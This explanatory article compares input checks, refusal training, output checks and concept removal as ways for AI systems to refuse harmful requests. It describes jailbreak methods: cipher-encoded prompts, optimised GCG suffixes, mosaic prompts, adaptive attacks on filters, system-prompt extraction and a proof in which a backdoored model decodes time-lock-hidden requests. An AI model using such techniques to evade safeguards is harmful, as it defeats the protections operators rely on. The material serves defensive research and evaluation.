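# Where refusals work best in a generative AI system: input checks, trained refusals, output checks and concept removal

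## The four places where a system can refuse

A generative AI system produces text, images or sound in response to a request. The companies that run these systems commonly prohibit help with weapons, for example, or fake sexual images of real people, and the system should refuse requests that break these rules. A system usually consists of several pieces of software working in sequence, and more than one of them can refuse.

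A refusal can come from an input classifier, a separate model that reads the request and can block it before generation starts. The generating model can also refuse if the developer has put it through refusal training, which teaches a model to decline certain requests or redirect them to something safe. An output classifier, also a separate model, can check what the generator produced and withhold it. In concept removal, the developer changes the training data or the weights (the numbers a model learns in training) so that the model cannot produce the unwanted content. People who work on language models mostly call this unlearning, and people who work on image models call it concept erasure.

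### Two requests, three systems

A workable system has to refuse a person who asks how to purify a restricted chemical for use as a weapon and answer a person who asks which household cleaners are dangerous to mix, even though the two requests use many of the same words.

In a text chatbot, the input classifier acts first and has only the request to go on. That is enough to block the weapons question as worded here, and blocking it early also saves the computation needed to generate an answer. The request alone is less likely to be enough against a jailbreak, which is a request written to get output the system should refuse. In *SoK*, a survey of jailbreak defences for language models, Wang, Ji and colleagues (2025) note that input checks can have difficulty detecting prompts that hide the harmful part inside innocent-looking text.

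If the request passes the input classifier, refusal training acts as the model starts computing an answer. The model has its own processing of the request as well as the request itself, so a disguise that got past the classifier may fail once the model decodes it. A developer can use the same information by adding an activation probe, a small classifier that reads the model's activations (the intermediate numbers the model computes for each piece of text). *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes this use of probes at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. Probes need access to the model's internals, so a business that rents a model through someone else's interface generally cannot add one.

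A system can also refuse at the output. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025), from an earlier Anthropic project, describes an output classifier that updates its score after every token (a word or a fragment of one) and cuts the answer off when the score gets too high. Any text already shown stays on the user's screen. The project's classifiers, like many in this field, are guard models, which are language models fine-tuned (trained further) to label text as safe or unsafe.

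A classifier that reads only the output can miss a harmful answer written in coded language. It may also flag a harmless answer to the cleaning question, because that answer has to name the toxic gas that two products give off. Cunningham and colleagues therefore use an exchange classifier, which judges the output together with the request that produced it. It first assesses the prompt alone, then checks again after each batch of tokens in the answer.

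Concept removal involves no check or decision when a request arrives. A model that never learned the restricted chemistry, or has lost it, will give a vague or wrong answer to someone who asks for it. How well it answers a harmless question about related chemistry depends on how precisely the developer removed the restricted material. Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026), in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, mention one data-filtering pipeline that discarded many benign documents along with the harmful ones.

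A user could also ask an image generator to draw the two answers as posters. According to OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.0 System Card* (2026), the company prompted its model for pictures such as infographics that could help a novice make dangerous substances, and a bioweapons expert judged that in limited cases the results were accurate enough to help.

OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.5 System Card* describes the checks on the successor. A language model compares the request with policy before anything reaches the generator. A second model, the monitor, then examines the text along with any pictures the user has uploaded, since a harmless photograph and a mild-sounding edit can violate policy together. The same monitor examines the finished picture before the user gets it. Checking a picture is easier than checking a chatbot's reply in one respect, because the user doesn't need to see any of the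 picture until the check is over.

Image systems also use training and data filtering to prevent unsafe output. OpenAI filters explicit material out of the training data, which is a partial form of concept removal. It also trained the 2.0 model's thinking mode, which reasons before generating an image, to turn an unsafe request into a safe one, so the weapons poster might become a general warning about toxic chemicals. For the 2.5 models, OpenAI therefore counts three outcomes: a safe picture, an unsafe picture that the checks blocked, and an unsafe picture that the user would have seen.

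Speech is harder to check because a voice carries more than words. According to HotHardware's *OpenAI's GPT-Live Lets ChatGPT Listen And Talk At The Same Time*, the original ChatGPT Voice used one model to transcribe the user's speech, a second to write a reply and a third to turn the reply into audio. In such a system, both chemistry questions become text, and text classifiers can do all the checking. OpenAI kept checking text with GPT-4o, its 2024 model. Maginative's *OpenAI Publishes GPT-4o Model Card Detailing Extensive Safety and Risk Mitigation Measures* describes a moderation classifier that ran over transcripts of both the incoming and the outgoing audio.

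However, a transcript cannot show that the model has started to imitate the user's voice, which GPT-4o rarely did in testing. DailyAI's *GPT-4o system card highlights weird voice assistant risks* reported that OpenAI built a separate output classifier to catch this by detecting any voice not on an approved list.

The current voice models listen and talk at the same time. OpenAI's *GPT-Live System Card* (2026) describes checks on both sides of the conversation as it happens. If they detect something unsafe, the system can steer the reply, interrupt it, play a spoken safety message or, in higher-risk cases, end the call. The listener will already have heard everything said before the interruption. GPT-Live can also hand harder work to another model, so whether the system refuses the weapons question may depend on that model's refusal training.

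### How a score becomes a decision

The classifiers in these systems typically give each item a score, say between 0 and 1, for how likely it is to break the policy. The operator picks a threshold, and the system blocks anything that scores above it. If the weapons question scores 0.97 and the cleaning question 0.30, any threshold between the two gets both right. But if someone disguises the weapons question well enough to lower its score to 0.25, no threshold sorts the pair correctly. At 0.2 the system blocks both, including the harmless cleaning question, and at 0.5 it lets both through. Moving the threshold trades one error for the other, so reducing both takes a better classifier or one with more information.

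Sharma and colleagues tried different combinations of thresholds for the input and output classifiers and kept the one that caught the most jailbreaks while staying under fixed limits on wrongly blocked harmless requests. One limit was an increase of at most 0.5%, relative to the unguarded system, on multi-turn queries from WildChat, a collection of real chatbot conversations. An earlier prototype that prioritized robustness refused about 44% of the traffic on Claude.ai, too much for a commercial product.

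How low a threshold can be set also depends on what happens to the items it flags. Cunningham and colleagues run a classifier that uses little compute on every exchange. They set its threshold low because a flag only sends the exchange to a more accurate classifier. About a tenth of traffic reaches this second classifier, which they set so that, on its own, it would flag 0.1% of WildChat.

A system can also soften a false alarm by giving the user something other than a refusal. When Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards fire, the system switches to a less capable model. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) reports that an update cut these switches by about 85% in testing. Anthropic chose a wider safety margin for cybersecurity because Fable 5.1 had stronger hacking abilities than its predecessor, and it accepted that the classifiers would keep blocking some benign or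 borderline work.

### Attack success, recall and false positives

The attack success rate is the share of attack attempts that a stated grader judges to have produced the forbidden output. Recall is the share of violating items that a check catches. The false-positive rate is the share of permitted items that the check blocks; when the items are requests, this is the false-refusal rate.

In an invented example, a tester sends a chatbot 200 jailbreak attempts and 1,000 harmless requests. Its refusal training makes the model decline 140 of the attempts. It answers the other 60 with forbidden content, and it answers all the harmless requests. An output classifier then checks every answer, using one of two thresholds.

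| | Higher threshold | Lower threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Forbidden answers blocked, of 60 | 54 | 57 |
| Recall of the output classifier | 90% | 95% |
| Forbidden answers that reach the attacker | 6 | 3 |
| Attack success rate, of 200 attempts | 3% | 1.5% |
| Harmless requests blocked, of 1,000 | 20 | 50 |
| False-positive rate | 2% | 5% |

Recall measures one check, while the attack success rate measures the whole system, including the model's own refusals. Wang and colleagues count an attack as successful only if the guardrail allows the exchange and the response is harmful. They separately report how often attacks pass the guardrail, the "pass guardrail rate", because a jailbreak can get past an input classifier and still fail when the model refuses it.

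Harmful requests are also far more common in test sets than in real use. If one exchange in a thousand contained a forbidden answer, then in a million exchanges the higher threshold would catch 900 of the 1,000 forbidden answers and wrongly block nearly 20,000 harmless exchanges. Tolerances like 0.1% seem more reasonable given that many wrongly blocked exchanges.

### Why attack success rates from different papers do not compare

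Comparing attack success rates from different papers is mostly not a reliable way to find the best defence, partly because the rates depend on the grader. In *The Missing Compliance Class*, Bin Safi (2026) had eight language models grade the same 900 chatbot responses using the same instructions. The share labelled as complying with the harmful request ranged from 1.0% to 24.8%, depending on the grader.

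On a second set of 900 responses, one grader found no compliance, yet it still agreed with the reference grader 78% of the time because so many responses were plain refusals. The smaller graders tended to label harmful answers "evasive", especially when the content was presented as fiction or history. Dropping the three worst graders reduces the spread on the first set to a factor of about two, which could still hide the difference between two decent defences.

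Using one grader throughout does not settle it either. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, show that if the true success rate is α, the measured rate will on average be

TPR × α + FPR × (1 − α)

where TPR is the share of real successes that the grader recognises and FPR is the share of failures that it counts as successes. Take two systems with a true rate of 50% each, and a grader that is right 80% of the time on both. If its TPR and FPR are 0.90 and 0.30 on one system, it reports 60%. If they are 0.76 and 0.16 on the other, it reports 46%. One system now looks clearly safer, and the whole gap is grader error.

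Attack sets also differ, and some include prompts that are not clearly harmful. In one published set of 160 "harmful" prompts, Chouldechova and colleagues found a request for tips on using adult dating apps. They judged that only one of the ten prompts in the set's political category would clearly violate OpenAI's policy if a model complied.

The number of tries matters even more. One paper credited its own method with 89% success against 31% for a rival, but the first figure took the best of 392 responses to each prompt, while the second allowed only one. An attack with a 1% chance per try will succeed at least once in 392 tries about 98% of the time (1 − 0.99³⁹² ≈ 0.98). In another test, 83% of unmodified prompts succeeded at least once when each was put to an older model, Llama 2 7B Chat, 50 times at a very random sampling setting.

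The last problem is the baseline, meaning how often the attacks work with no defence in place. Sharma and colleagues tested Claude 3.5 Sonnet with refusal training and no classifiers, and attacks succeeded about 14% of the time in one test and 86% in another. The first figure is low mainly because most of the prompts were weak, and even a version with no safety training gave only about 16% on them. They were a random sample of what participants in a bug-bounty programme had submitted. For the second test, the researchers kept only prompts that worked on an unguarded model. They also used a newer version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet and a lower pass mark, so even these two numbers, from one paper, are not comparable.

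The pass mark is part of rubric grading, which scores how much of an unguarded model's harmful detail an answer contains. First, the unguarded model, which has no training to avoid harm, answers the forbidden question. A language model turns the key content of such answers into a rubric, a list of items worth points. A grader then scores the answer under test against the rubric and compares the total with the unguarded model's average.

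If that average were 16 points, an answer would need half of it, 8 points, to count as a successful attack in the first test. In the second, an answer had to cover only a quarter of the unguarded model's topics, including at least two distinct harmful topics. An answer that scored 5 points could therefore fail the first test and pass the second.

Grading answers against a rubric is better than checking only whether the model refused, because an answer that isn't a refusal but contains nothing dangerous should score close to zero. But participants in the bounty programme found that very long answers gained points simply for their length, and that some requests still scored after they had reworded them into something nearly innocent. Sharma and colleagues concluded that their attackers had mostly beaten the grading rather than the classifiers. They may well be right, but they built the classifiers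 and so had an interest in reaching that conclusion.

### Who controls the model

A refusal is of little use if the user can switch it off, and whether they can depends on how the developer provides the model. The simplest case is a hosted service. The Combating Terrorism Center at West Point's *Guardrails Under Test* describes a closed model as one that people can reach only through the developer's own interface. This lets the developer monitor how each customer uses the model, and change or withdraw it at any time. The developer keeps control of all four refusals, so an attacker can change only the request.

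Some hosted services also let customers fine-tune a model. The customer supplies training examples, and the provider trains a version of the model on them and hosts it. The provider can still use its classifiers to check that version's inputs and outputs, but fine-tuning changes the weights, which refusal training and concept removal both depend on. Casper and colleagues note that several research groups have shown attacks through these fine-tuning interfaces.

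This situation is getting rarer at one large provider. OpenAI closed self-serve fine-tuning on May 7, 2026 to organisations that had not used it before, and will stop accepting new jobs from the remaining customers on January 6, 2027. Customers' existing fine-tuned models will keep running until OpenAI retires their base models. According to Tessl, a software vendor and not a strong source on this, business customers can still fine-tune Google's and Anthropic's models through cloud platforms.

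Anyone can download, run and alter an open-weight model. Developers can publish input and output classifiers alongside it, but Casper and colleagues call these trivial to disable, because the user can just run the model without them. That leaves only the safeguards built into the weights, which users can retrain. Thousands of open text models already circulate in versions fine-tuned to remove their safeguards. They think enough data and training can undo any model's safeguards, so the realistic aim is to make that laborious. Developers also cannot recall or patch copies that people already have, and OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss-120b had more than three million downloads a month when Casper and colleagues wrote.

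To find the most reliable of the four refusals in each of these three situations, we compare how often attacks get through, how many legitimate requests the system turns away, and whether the refusal still works when someone rewords the request or retrains the model.

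## What can be proved about filters

Two groups of researchers have proved limits on filters, meaning input and output classifiers that run outside the generating model. Unlike measured attack success rates, these proofs do not depend on the grader, the attack set or the number of tries, but they cover only systems that meet their assumptions.

### Programs and coded answers

Glukhov, Shumailov and colleagues (2023), in *LLM Censorship*, start from the difference between syntactic and semantic rules. A syntactic rule forbids particular strings, such as slurs on a list, and a computer can check it exactly. A semantic rule forbids a meaning, such as instructions for committing a crime. Most of what AI companies prohibit falls under semantic rules.

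Glukhov and colleagues' first result concerns programs, which users paste into chatbots and chatbots also write. By Rice's theorem, from 1953, no algorithm can decide correctly for every program whether it has a given behaviour, if some programs have that behaviour and others don't. Acting as malware is one such behaviour, so whether a program is permitted is undecidable in general. The theorem assumes computers with unlimited memory, and the researchers accept that it doesn't technically apply to real ones. It also rules out only a classifier that is always right. A classifier could still block every program it can't confirm is permitted, but it would wrongly refuse many.

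A second result holds even when inputs and outputs are limited in length. It assumes that a user can get the model to apply any reversible code to its answer and can decode the result. For any harmless sentence, some reversible code turns a forbidden answer into that sentence. A classifier that reads only the output cannot determine which code the user chose, so it must block everything or allow everything.

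In practice, a user can't pick such a convenient code without already having the answer. Real attackers use general-purpose ciphers instead, and their output tends to look like gibberish, which a classifier can block. Glukhov and colleagues also note that the result doesn't extend to checks that use the request and the output together, as an exchange classifier does.

### Forbidden answers built from permitted pieces

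Another argument by Glukhov and colleagues does apply to exchange classifiers. In what they call a mosaic prompt, an attacker asks for harmless parts of a forbidden answer and combines them afterwards. Their example is ransomware, which encrypts a victim's files until the victim pays. Individual functions in such a program can be harmless, and a user could request them in separate conversations. Each exchange is permitted, so even a perfect classifier would let them all through.

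The argument holds even for a system with only two permitted outputs. A user could let one stand for 0 and the other for 1, then extract a forbidden answer one bit at a time. At eight bits per character, a 1,000-character answer would take 8,000 conversations, and the input check would have to let the instructions through each time, so this version matters less in practice than in the proof.

The attacker also has to know how the pieces fit together. A filter allows every letter of the alphabet, for example, but nobody can arrange letters into a forbidden recipe without already knowing the recipe. Mosaic attacks should therefore help people with some expertise more than they help novices.

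Glukhov and colleagues suggest borrowing methods from computer security, such as access controls and user monitoring. A hosted service can look at all of a customer's requests together, which might reveal a pattern that individual requests don't show. Nobody can do that for an open-weight model running on someone's own computer.

### A filter that is much faster than the model

Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2025), in *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment*, prove a limit on input filters that involves only a single prompt. The limit arises because operators want an input classifier to use much less computing power than the model it protects. An attacker can therefore hide a request behind a calculation that the model can finish and the classifier can't.

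Let G be a generator of innocent prompts, such as a language model imitating ordinary users. The filter must accept nearly everything G produces, because otherwise it could block every prompt. G must also have high entropy, meaning it can produce a very large number of different prompts. The theorem also relies on time-lock puzzles, which are quick to create but take about t sequential steps to solve, however many processors the solver has.

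The theorem is that for every such G there exist an adversarial generator G′, about as fast as G, and a language model M′ that gives harmful answers to the prompts G′ writes. If time-lock puzzles exist, no prompt filter that runs significantly faster than M′ can tell these prompts from the prompts G writes.

In the formal version, the time M′ takes per token grows in proportion to t, and the filter must take far fewer than t^ε steps, for some constant ε between 0 and 1. For example, if ε is ½ and t is a trillion, t^ε is a million. M′ responds to almost all innocent prompts exactly as an ordinary model would, so routine testing would be unlikely to expose it.

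A filter that can't tell the attacks from the innocent prompts will block almost the same share of each. If it blocks 1% of the innocent prompts, it will block about 1% of the attacks.

Ball and colleagues prove this by constructing G′ and M′:

1. G′ creates a time-lock puzzle and encrypts a harmful request, using the puzzle's solution as the key.
2. It processes the puzzle so that the puzzle and the encrypted request together look like a string of random bits.
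3. It then writes a prompt the way G would, except that wherever G would choose a token at random, the next bits of the string decide the choice. The result reads like any other prompt from G.
4. M′ works backwards from the prompt to the bits, solves the puzzle, decrypts the request and answers it. If nothing decrypts, it answers the prompt as written.
5. A filter that could tell these prompts from G's could also tell the string from truly random bits. Under the time-lock assumption, a fast filter can't do that.

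Recovering the bits in step 4 is difficult because a word may not reveal which bits produced it. If G picks a word with probability ¾, for example, two random bits settle the choice, but three of their four combinations lead to that word. Ball and colleagues' method reuses the leftover randomness in later choices, so that the whole text determines every bit. G needs high entropy because, if a prompt leaves it few random choices, the text can't carry enough bits for a puzzle.

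The puzzle comes from Rivest, Shamir and Wagner (1996). Its creator multiplies two large secret primes, p and q, to get n, and picks a random number r. The solution is

r^(2^t) mod n

where "mod n" means the remainder after division by n. Without p and q, a solver is believed to have to square r again and again, t times in a row. The creator can first replace the huge exponent 2^t with its remainder after division by (p − 1)(q − 1), which makes the calculation short. In a toy case with p = 7, q = 11, r = 2 and t = 10, a solver squares ten times and arrives at 16. The creator works out that 1,024 leaves a remainder of 4 when divided by 60, and gets 2⁴ = 16 at once.

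Ball and colleagues also prove versions that hold against any filter running in polynomial time, the usual definition of feasible computation. In these versions, M′ either shares a secret key with the attacker or has a public key that the attacker can use. Either arrangement amounts to a backdoor that someone would have to have put in the model.

### Harm that the output doesn't reveal

Ball and colleagues prove a result about output classifiers that holds even if the filter has more computing power than the model and reads both the prompt and the answer. The result relies on a different assumption about harm, which is that there is some measure of how harmful each output turns out to be in the world, but neither the model nor the filter can consult it.

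If secure time-lock puzzles exist, then for every model M there is another model M′, about as fast, whose outputs are harmful by some measure but which no efficient filter can tell from M's. M′ hides a message in ordinary-looking text, locked with a puzzle that takes too long for the filter to solve. The harm occurs when someone later does the computation needed to unlock the message.

That is very different from a chatbot explaining in plain words how to purify a restricted chemical. Ball and colleagues acknowledge that output filters are trivial to build when harm is easy to recognise, as in the Purple Problem, an experiment that forbids only the word "purple". They give a business plan that cuts costs by subtly recommending the exclusion of certain clients as an example of harm that is hard to recognise.

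Another proof covers filters that rewrite a prompt instead of blocking it. It relies on watermarks, which are hidden statistical marks in generated text. If a watermark can survive a certain class of edits, an attacker can hide a harmful request so that it survives a filter limited to the same edits. Paraphrasing every prompt is therefore not a guaranteed defence either.

### How much this matters in practice

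The theorems prove that some model and some prompts defeat the filter. They don't establish how often attacks succeed, so a filter could stop 99.9% of the attacks people actually send without contradicting the theorems. M′ is also a strange model, built to look for puzzles in its prompts. Ball and colleagues concede that its behaviour is contrived, but they compare it to a weakness in Ethereum smart contracts that looked like a theoretical edge case until attackers used it in 2016 to steal more than $60 million.

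The better evidence that the idea matters comes from ordinary models, which can decode text when a user asks. The conference version of the paper, *Computational Barriers to Filtering for AI Alignment* (Ball, Gluch and colleagues, 2026), tested 1,097 jailbreaks against two small guard models, Llama Guard 2 and ShieldGemma. Each guard model checked the prompt and then the answer. The models generating the answers had been fine-tuned to answer harmful questions, so the filters were the only defence.

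About 34% of the jailbreaks got past Llama Guard's input check and 79% got past ShieldGemma's. Depending on the generator, 20–23% got past both of Llama Guard's checks and 66–71% got past both of ShieldGemma's. When the researchers encoded the prompts with simple ciphers, as many as 88% got past the input check with Llama Guard and 92% with ShieldGemma.

These figures count prompts that got past a filter, so they overstate the number of successful attacks. The guard models also date from 2024 and have only 8 billion and 2 billion parameters. Still, a cipher simple enough to solve by hand hid most of the prompts from them. Ball and colleagues also give two examples in which the encoded version of a jailbreak worked better than the plain one against Gemini 2.5 Flash, a Google model from 2025.

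The theorems rule out a guarantee from a filter that uses little compute, but an operator may reasonably settle for a low failure rate. The theorems therefore don't support the stronger conclusion drawn from them, that resources invested in safety must match or exceed those invested in capability.

The theorems also don't establish how small a guard model can be. The formal theorem doesn't cover a guard with a hundredth of the generator's computing power, because that ratio stays fixed as both grow, while t^ε becomes an ever smaller fraction of t. The number of sequential steps may matter more than size, because extra processors don't help solve the puzzle. A classifier that reads a prompt in one pass takes few such steps compared with a model that reasons at length before it answers.

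### Whether the cryptography still holds

The repeated-squaring puzzle fails if someone can factor n quickly, because anyone who knows p and q can take the shortcut. A large enough quantum computer could factor n quickly, but none exists yet. RSA encryption depends on the same kind of number, and in November 2026 rumours spread that an AI company had broken its common 2,048-bit form. The Straits Times' *German cybersecurity agency examines claim RSA-2048 encryption was cracked* (2026) reported that the German agency was reviewing the claim and that no AI lab had confirmed it. Martin (2026), in *AI ‘encryption-breaking’ discovery is not a threat, cryptographers say*, called the claims about RSA false.

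On December 2, US agencies announced that AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting some cryptography in current use. Matishak and Martin (2026), in *Feds*, reported that the agencies saw no immediate and widespread threat, and that the National Security Agency still suggested 3,072-bit RSA as a possible stopgap. Martin (2026), in *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research*, reported that a British official confirmed the next day that the discovery was new and valid but declined to name the algorithms. No public evidence therefore overturns the factoring assumption, but outsiders can't be sure that the unpublished discovery doesn't affect it.

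Researchers have also built time-lock puzzles from lattice problems, which may resist quantum computers. On November 30, Anthropic published a quantum attack on some structured lattice problems. CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026), by a panel of cryptographers, notes that Anthropic found no better attack using ordinary computers and that its other results strengthen the case for unstructured lattices. Lattice-based puzzles could be a fallback. Ball and colleagues say other time-lock puzzles are easy to adapt, although their formal theorem assumes repeated squaring.

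Unusually for cryptography, breaking the puzzle would help the defender, because a fast filter could then open it. Such a break would not affect the simple ciphers used in the experiments.

### What the proofs imply for the four places

Input classifiers are the most limited by these results, because they have no answer to examine and usually use much less compute than the generator. Blocking text that looks encoded would stop the simple ciphers, but not the prompts in the theorem, which look ordinary.

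An output classifier can detect a harmful answer in plain language, however the attacker disguised the request. It can't stop someone from assembling a harmful answer from permitted pieces collected in separate conversations, even if it also checks the requests.

With refusal training, the judge and the generator are the same model, so there is no gap in computing power, but the model may still comply with a hidden request after decoding it. Ball and colleagues cite research suggesting that safety training mainly changes the first few tokens of a reply, which could be too early if the model decodes the request later. They also describe a follow-up attack in which Fairoze and colleagues hid requests behind a computation and got harmful output from Gemini, DeepSeek, Grok and Mistral chatbots. Glukhov and colleagues cite a separate proof that if a model has any chance of producing bad output,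 some prompts will bring it out. Like the filter theorems, that proof gives no rate. An activation probe could catch what the trained refusal misses, and these theorems don't cover it because it reads the model's internals.

Ball and colleagues' prompt theorem assumes that the model has the knowledge needed to answer a harmful request, and concept removal takes that knowledge away. M′ answers a hidden request only as well as the ordinary model would answer it openly, so hiding the request gains nothing if the ordinary model lacks the knowledge. Mosaic prompts remain a problem, because a model that has lost a forbidden recipe may still supply many of its harmless steps, and removing those too would make the model less useful to other users.

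## Experiments that change only the place of refusal

The impossibility proofs don't show whether an operator with one good classifier should run it on requests or on answers. An experiment can test this by moving only the check and keeping the forbidden content, the prompts and the grader the same. Few studies do this, and the one that best isolates the question uses a harmless topic as the forbidden content.

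### The Purple Problem

*Testing the Limits of Jailbreaking Defenses with the Purple Problem* (Kim, Kotha and Raghunathan, 2024) divides a defence into a definition of unsafe outputs and the enforcement of that definition. The definition may be a written rule or a trained classifier. Enforcement may act on the request, the model's weights or the answer to keep unsafe outputs from the user. When a chatbot gives out a dangerous recipe, either part may have failed, and most tests don't show which.

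To test enforcement separately from the definition of unsafe output, the researchers forbade a word. They defined an output as unsafe if and only if it contains "purple" or "Purple". A computer can apply this definition without error, so every failure is a failure of enforcement.

Kim and colleagues had ChatGPT write 3,552 questions containing the word, on 17 topics from fairy tales to sport. They then tested Vicuna, Llama 2 Chat and an instruction-tuned Llama, three open-weight models with about 7 billion parameters each. With no defence, the models avoided the word on only 11–15% of the 285 test questions, a share the researchers call the defence success rate.

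### How preference training works

For refusal training, Kim and colleagues mainly used direct preference optimisation (DPO), which Rafailov and colleagues introduced in 2023. Each training example consists of a prompt x, a preferred answer y₊ and a rejected answer y₋. In this case the preferred answer avoided the word and the rejected one used it. A developer who wants refusals can make a refusal the preferred answer to a harmful request and a compliant reply the rejected one. Training adjusts the weights to reduce this loss, averaged over the examples:

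−log σ( β log [π(y₊|x) / π₀(y₊|x)] − β log [π(y₋|x) / π₀(y₋|x)] )

Here π(y|x) is the probability that the model gives answer y to prompt x, and π₀(y|x) is the same probability for a copy of the model frozen before training. The function σ turns any number into a value between 0 and 1. The smaller β is, the further the model has to move from the frozen copy to reduce the loss by a given amount.

At the start, the two copies are identical, so both logarithms are 0 and the loss is −log ½, about 0.69. If training makes the preferred answer twice as likely as before and the rejected answer a hundredth as likely as before, the loss falls to about 0.005 with β = 1, the value used for Vicuna.

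The loss measures the model's preferences only on the training prompts. Whether the model behaves the same way on a very different prompt depends on how well the training generalises.

### Attacks on the trained models

All three DPO models avoided the word "violet" on 100% of the ordinary test questions, and a tenth of the training data was enough to achieve this. The models also avoided it at least 98% of the time on questions translated into French.

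The researchers then attacked the models with GCG, which uses a model's weights to search automatically for a string of tokens that makes a chosen reply more likely. When they added such a string to the end of each question, the models avoided the word at most 3.5% of the time, less often than the untrained models had on plain questions.

Training did make the attack need more computation. For the Llama model, the suffix had to be 100 tokens long instead of 20, and the search took 500 steps instead of 100. Still, a search took about 12 hours on average on one graphics processor, which is little computing time for an attack that then works on nearly every question.

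Kim and colleagues next tried adversarial training, in which they trained the models further with known suffixes attached to half the prompts. The retrained models resisted new suffixes from the same source every time. But when the researchers ran the suffix search again on the retrained models, the defence success rate fell to between 0% and 8.7%. The attack worked on Llama 2 Chat only after they removed the template that normally wraps a user's message, which a customer of a hosted chatbot usually can't do.

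Adversarial training against one kind of attack also made models worse at handling a simple change of language. On the French questions, which involved no attack, defence success dropped to 68%, 25% and 73%.

The researchers also added three input defences to the DPO models. The first used ChatGPT to paraphrase each prompt, and the second put examples of refusals before the prompt. Because optimised suffixes look like gibberish, the third blocked prompts with high perplexity, a measure of how unlikely a text is according to a language model. The table gives defence success across the three models.

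| Defence | Ordinary questions | Suffixes made for the DPO model | Attack adapted to the defence |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO alone | 100% | 0–3.5% | – |
| DPO and adversarial training | 99.3–100% | 100% | 0–8.7% |
| DPO and paraphrasing | 100% | 99.6–100% | 10.2–37.5% |
| DPO and refusal examples | 100% | 0–100% | 0–6.7% |
| DPO and perplexity filter | 100% | 100% | 0–24.2% |

Three of these defences looked almost perfect until someone designed attacks specifically for them. These adaptive attacks were simple. For example, diluting the suffix with ordinary prose was enough to beat the perplexity filter.

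Kim and colleagues conclude that attackers can always exploit the gap between an input rule and the real definition of an unsafe output. The experiment is weaker evidence for "always" than for the rest of the conclusion, because none of the three input defences was a guard model trained to recognise requests for purple.

They also assumed that the attacker knows the model's weights. Users of an open-weight model know them but can skip any output check, while an attacker on a hosted service normally has to develop suffixes on another model and hope they transfer. The comparison with output checks therefore assumes an attacker who knows the weights but can't skip the check, and few real attackers are in that position.

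### Why checking the answer can't fail here

A program that searches the finished answer for the word "purple" and withholds any match solves the Purple Problem. It blocks answers by the same rule that defines a violation, so no suffix added to the prompt can get a violation past it. Its 100% success rate follows from that definition and doesn't need to be measured.

It also depends on the researchers' definition of an unsafe reply. When they attacked Llama 2 Chat, they got replies such as "PUrPlE", which are safe under that definition although any reader would recognise the word. Even this rule has borderline cases, and a rule against helping someone make a weapon will have many.

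Kim and colleagues accept that real harms lack such a definition. An attacker can then aim for harmful answers that the definition in use misses. They demonstrate the problem with existing benchmarks. On DecodingTrust, a toxicity test, five models had produced toxic text 32–92% of the time. Filtering with Perspective API cut this to zero without lowering scores on a set of reading-comprehension questions. But Perspective API also grades the benchmark, so the result is weak evidence that the text was no longer toxic.

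A poor definition can also make a filter reject harmless answers. The classifier from HarmBench, a jailbreak benchmark, rejected 64.3% of Llama 2 Chat's reading-comprehension answers when the researchers used it as a filter. One rejected answer named Switzerland and the Netherlands as early destinations of Huguenot emigrants.

An output check is therefore as reliable as its definition of what to block. Refusal training and input checks are subject to the same errors in that definition, and they add errors in enforcement, which were very large in this experiment.

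### Protecting a known secret

Some real applications have a definition as exact as the purple one. Businesses often put passwords or access keys in the system prompt, the hidden instructions a chatbot receives before the user's message, so the forbidden output is a known string.

In *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models*, Deep, Emmons and colleagues (2026) turned off Gemini 2.5 Pro's built-in safety filters and put three secrets in its system prompt. Another system running on Gemini sent ten attacks per round for up to 500 rounds, keeping the most successful ones and rewriting them for the next round.

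Rules in the system prompt against revealing credentials lasted 49 rounds before an attack scored 0.9 out of 1, roughly the score for leaking all three secrets. The longest-lasting defence based on instructions to the model held for 277 rounds. An input check failed first, at round 39, even though it combined a list of known attack phrases with a classifier. The theorem about fast filters can't explain this failure, because the classifier was as capable as the model it protected; both ran on Gemini 2.5 Pro. Deep and colleagues attribute the failure to the practically unlimited number of ways to word a request.

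Nothing leaked when an output check blocked any reply containing text from the system prompt. The researchers tested the check three times alone and three times combined with the other defences, with 5,000 attacks per run. They report no leaks in 15,000 attacks, though six such runs would make 30,000. When they removed the output check from the combination, 23 of 5,000 attacks leaked fragments, but none leaked a whole secret.

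This zero follows from the test's design almost as directly as the purple one, because the scoring program looked for text from the system prompt, as the filter did. A reply that encoded a key, or spelled it out one character at a time, could have passed the filter and not been counted as a leak. Deep and colleagues acknowledge this and suggest adding a check on the meaning of replies. They report no test on legitimate requests. Most of them work for Swept AI, which sells security testing for such systems, and the paper recommends the company's product.

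The instructions tested aren't refusal training, but the researchers also ran a smaller test of what developers' own training achieves. Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, with default safety settings and no added defence, each leaked all three secrets. Gemini and GPT-5.4 took no more than 10 rounds, and Claude took 300. The attacker ran on the same model as its target, so Claude may have lasted longer partly because it was a less effective attacker.

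They advise keeping secrets out of the prompt wherever possible, so that the model has none to reveal. This is the closest any of these experiments comes to concept removal, and it doesn't depend on recognising a leak.

### Adding classifiers one at a time

Nobody can list every string that would help someone make a chemical weapon, so an output check for them needs a trained classifier, which can make mistakes because its definition of harmful text is learned. Sharma and colleagues measured what each layer added at Anthropic, using the random sample of bug-bounty prompts on which about 14% of attacks succeeded with refusal training alone.

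| System | Attack success rate |
|---|---|
| No safety training | about 16% |
| Refusal training | about 14% |
| Refusal training and input classifier | 2% |
| Refusal training, input classifier and output classifier | 0.5% |

The test doesn't show that the input classifier provides most of the protection and refusal training almost none.

The participants wrote these prompts against the complete system, which included refusal training and both classifiers. They had every reason to drop wording that the model refused and keep wording that it accepted, so refusal training faced prompts already adapted to it. The classifiers faced adapted prompts too and still stopped most of the successful ones, which is more impressive. However, this was the early prototype that refused too much for commercial use. A later version did better on the same prompts while refusing about 1.74% of ordinary traffic,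 but the participants hadn't written the prompts to beat that version.

The order of the layers matters even more. Sharma and colleagues added the output classifier last, when only 2% of attacks still succeeded, and it stopped three-quarters of those. They don't report how it performed without the input classifier.

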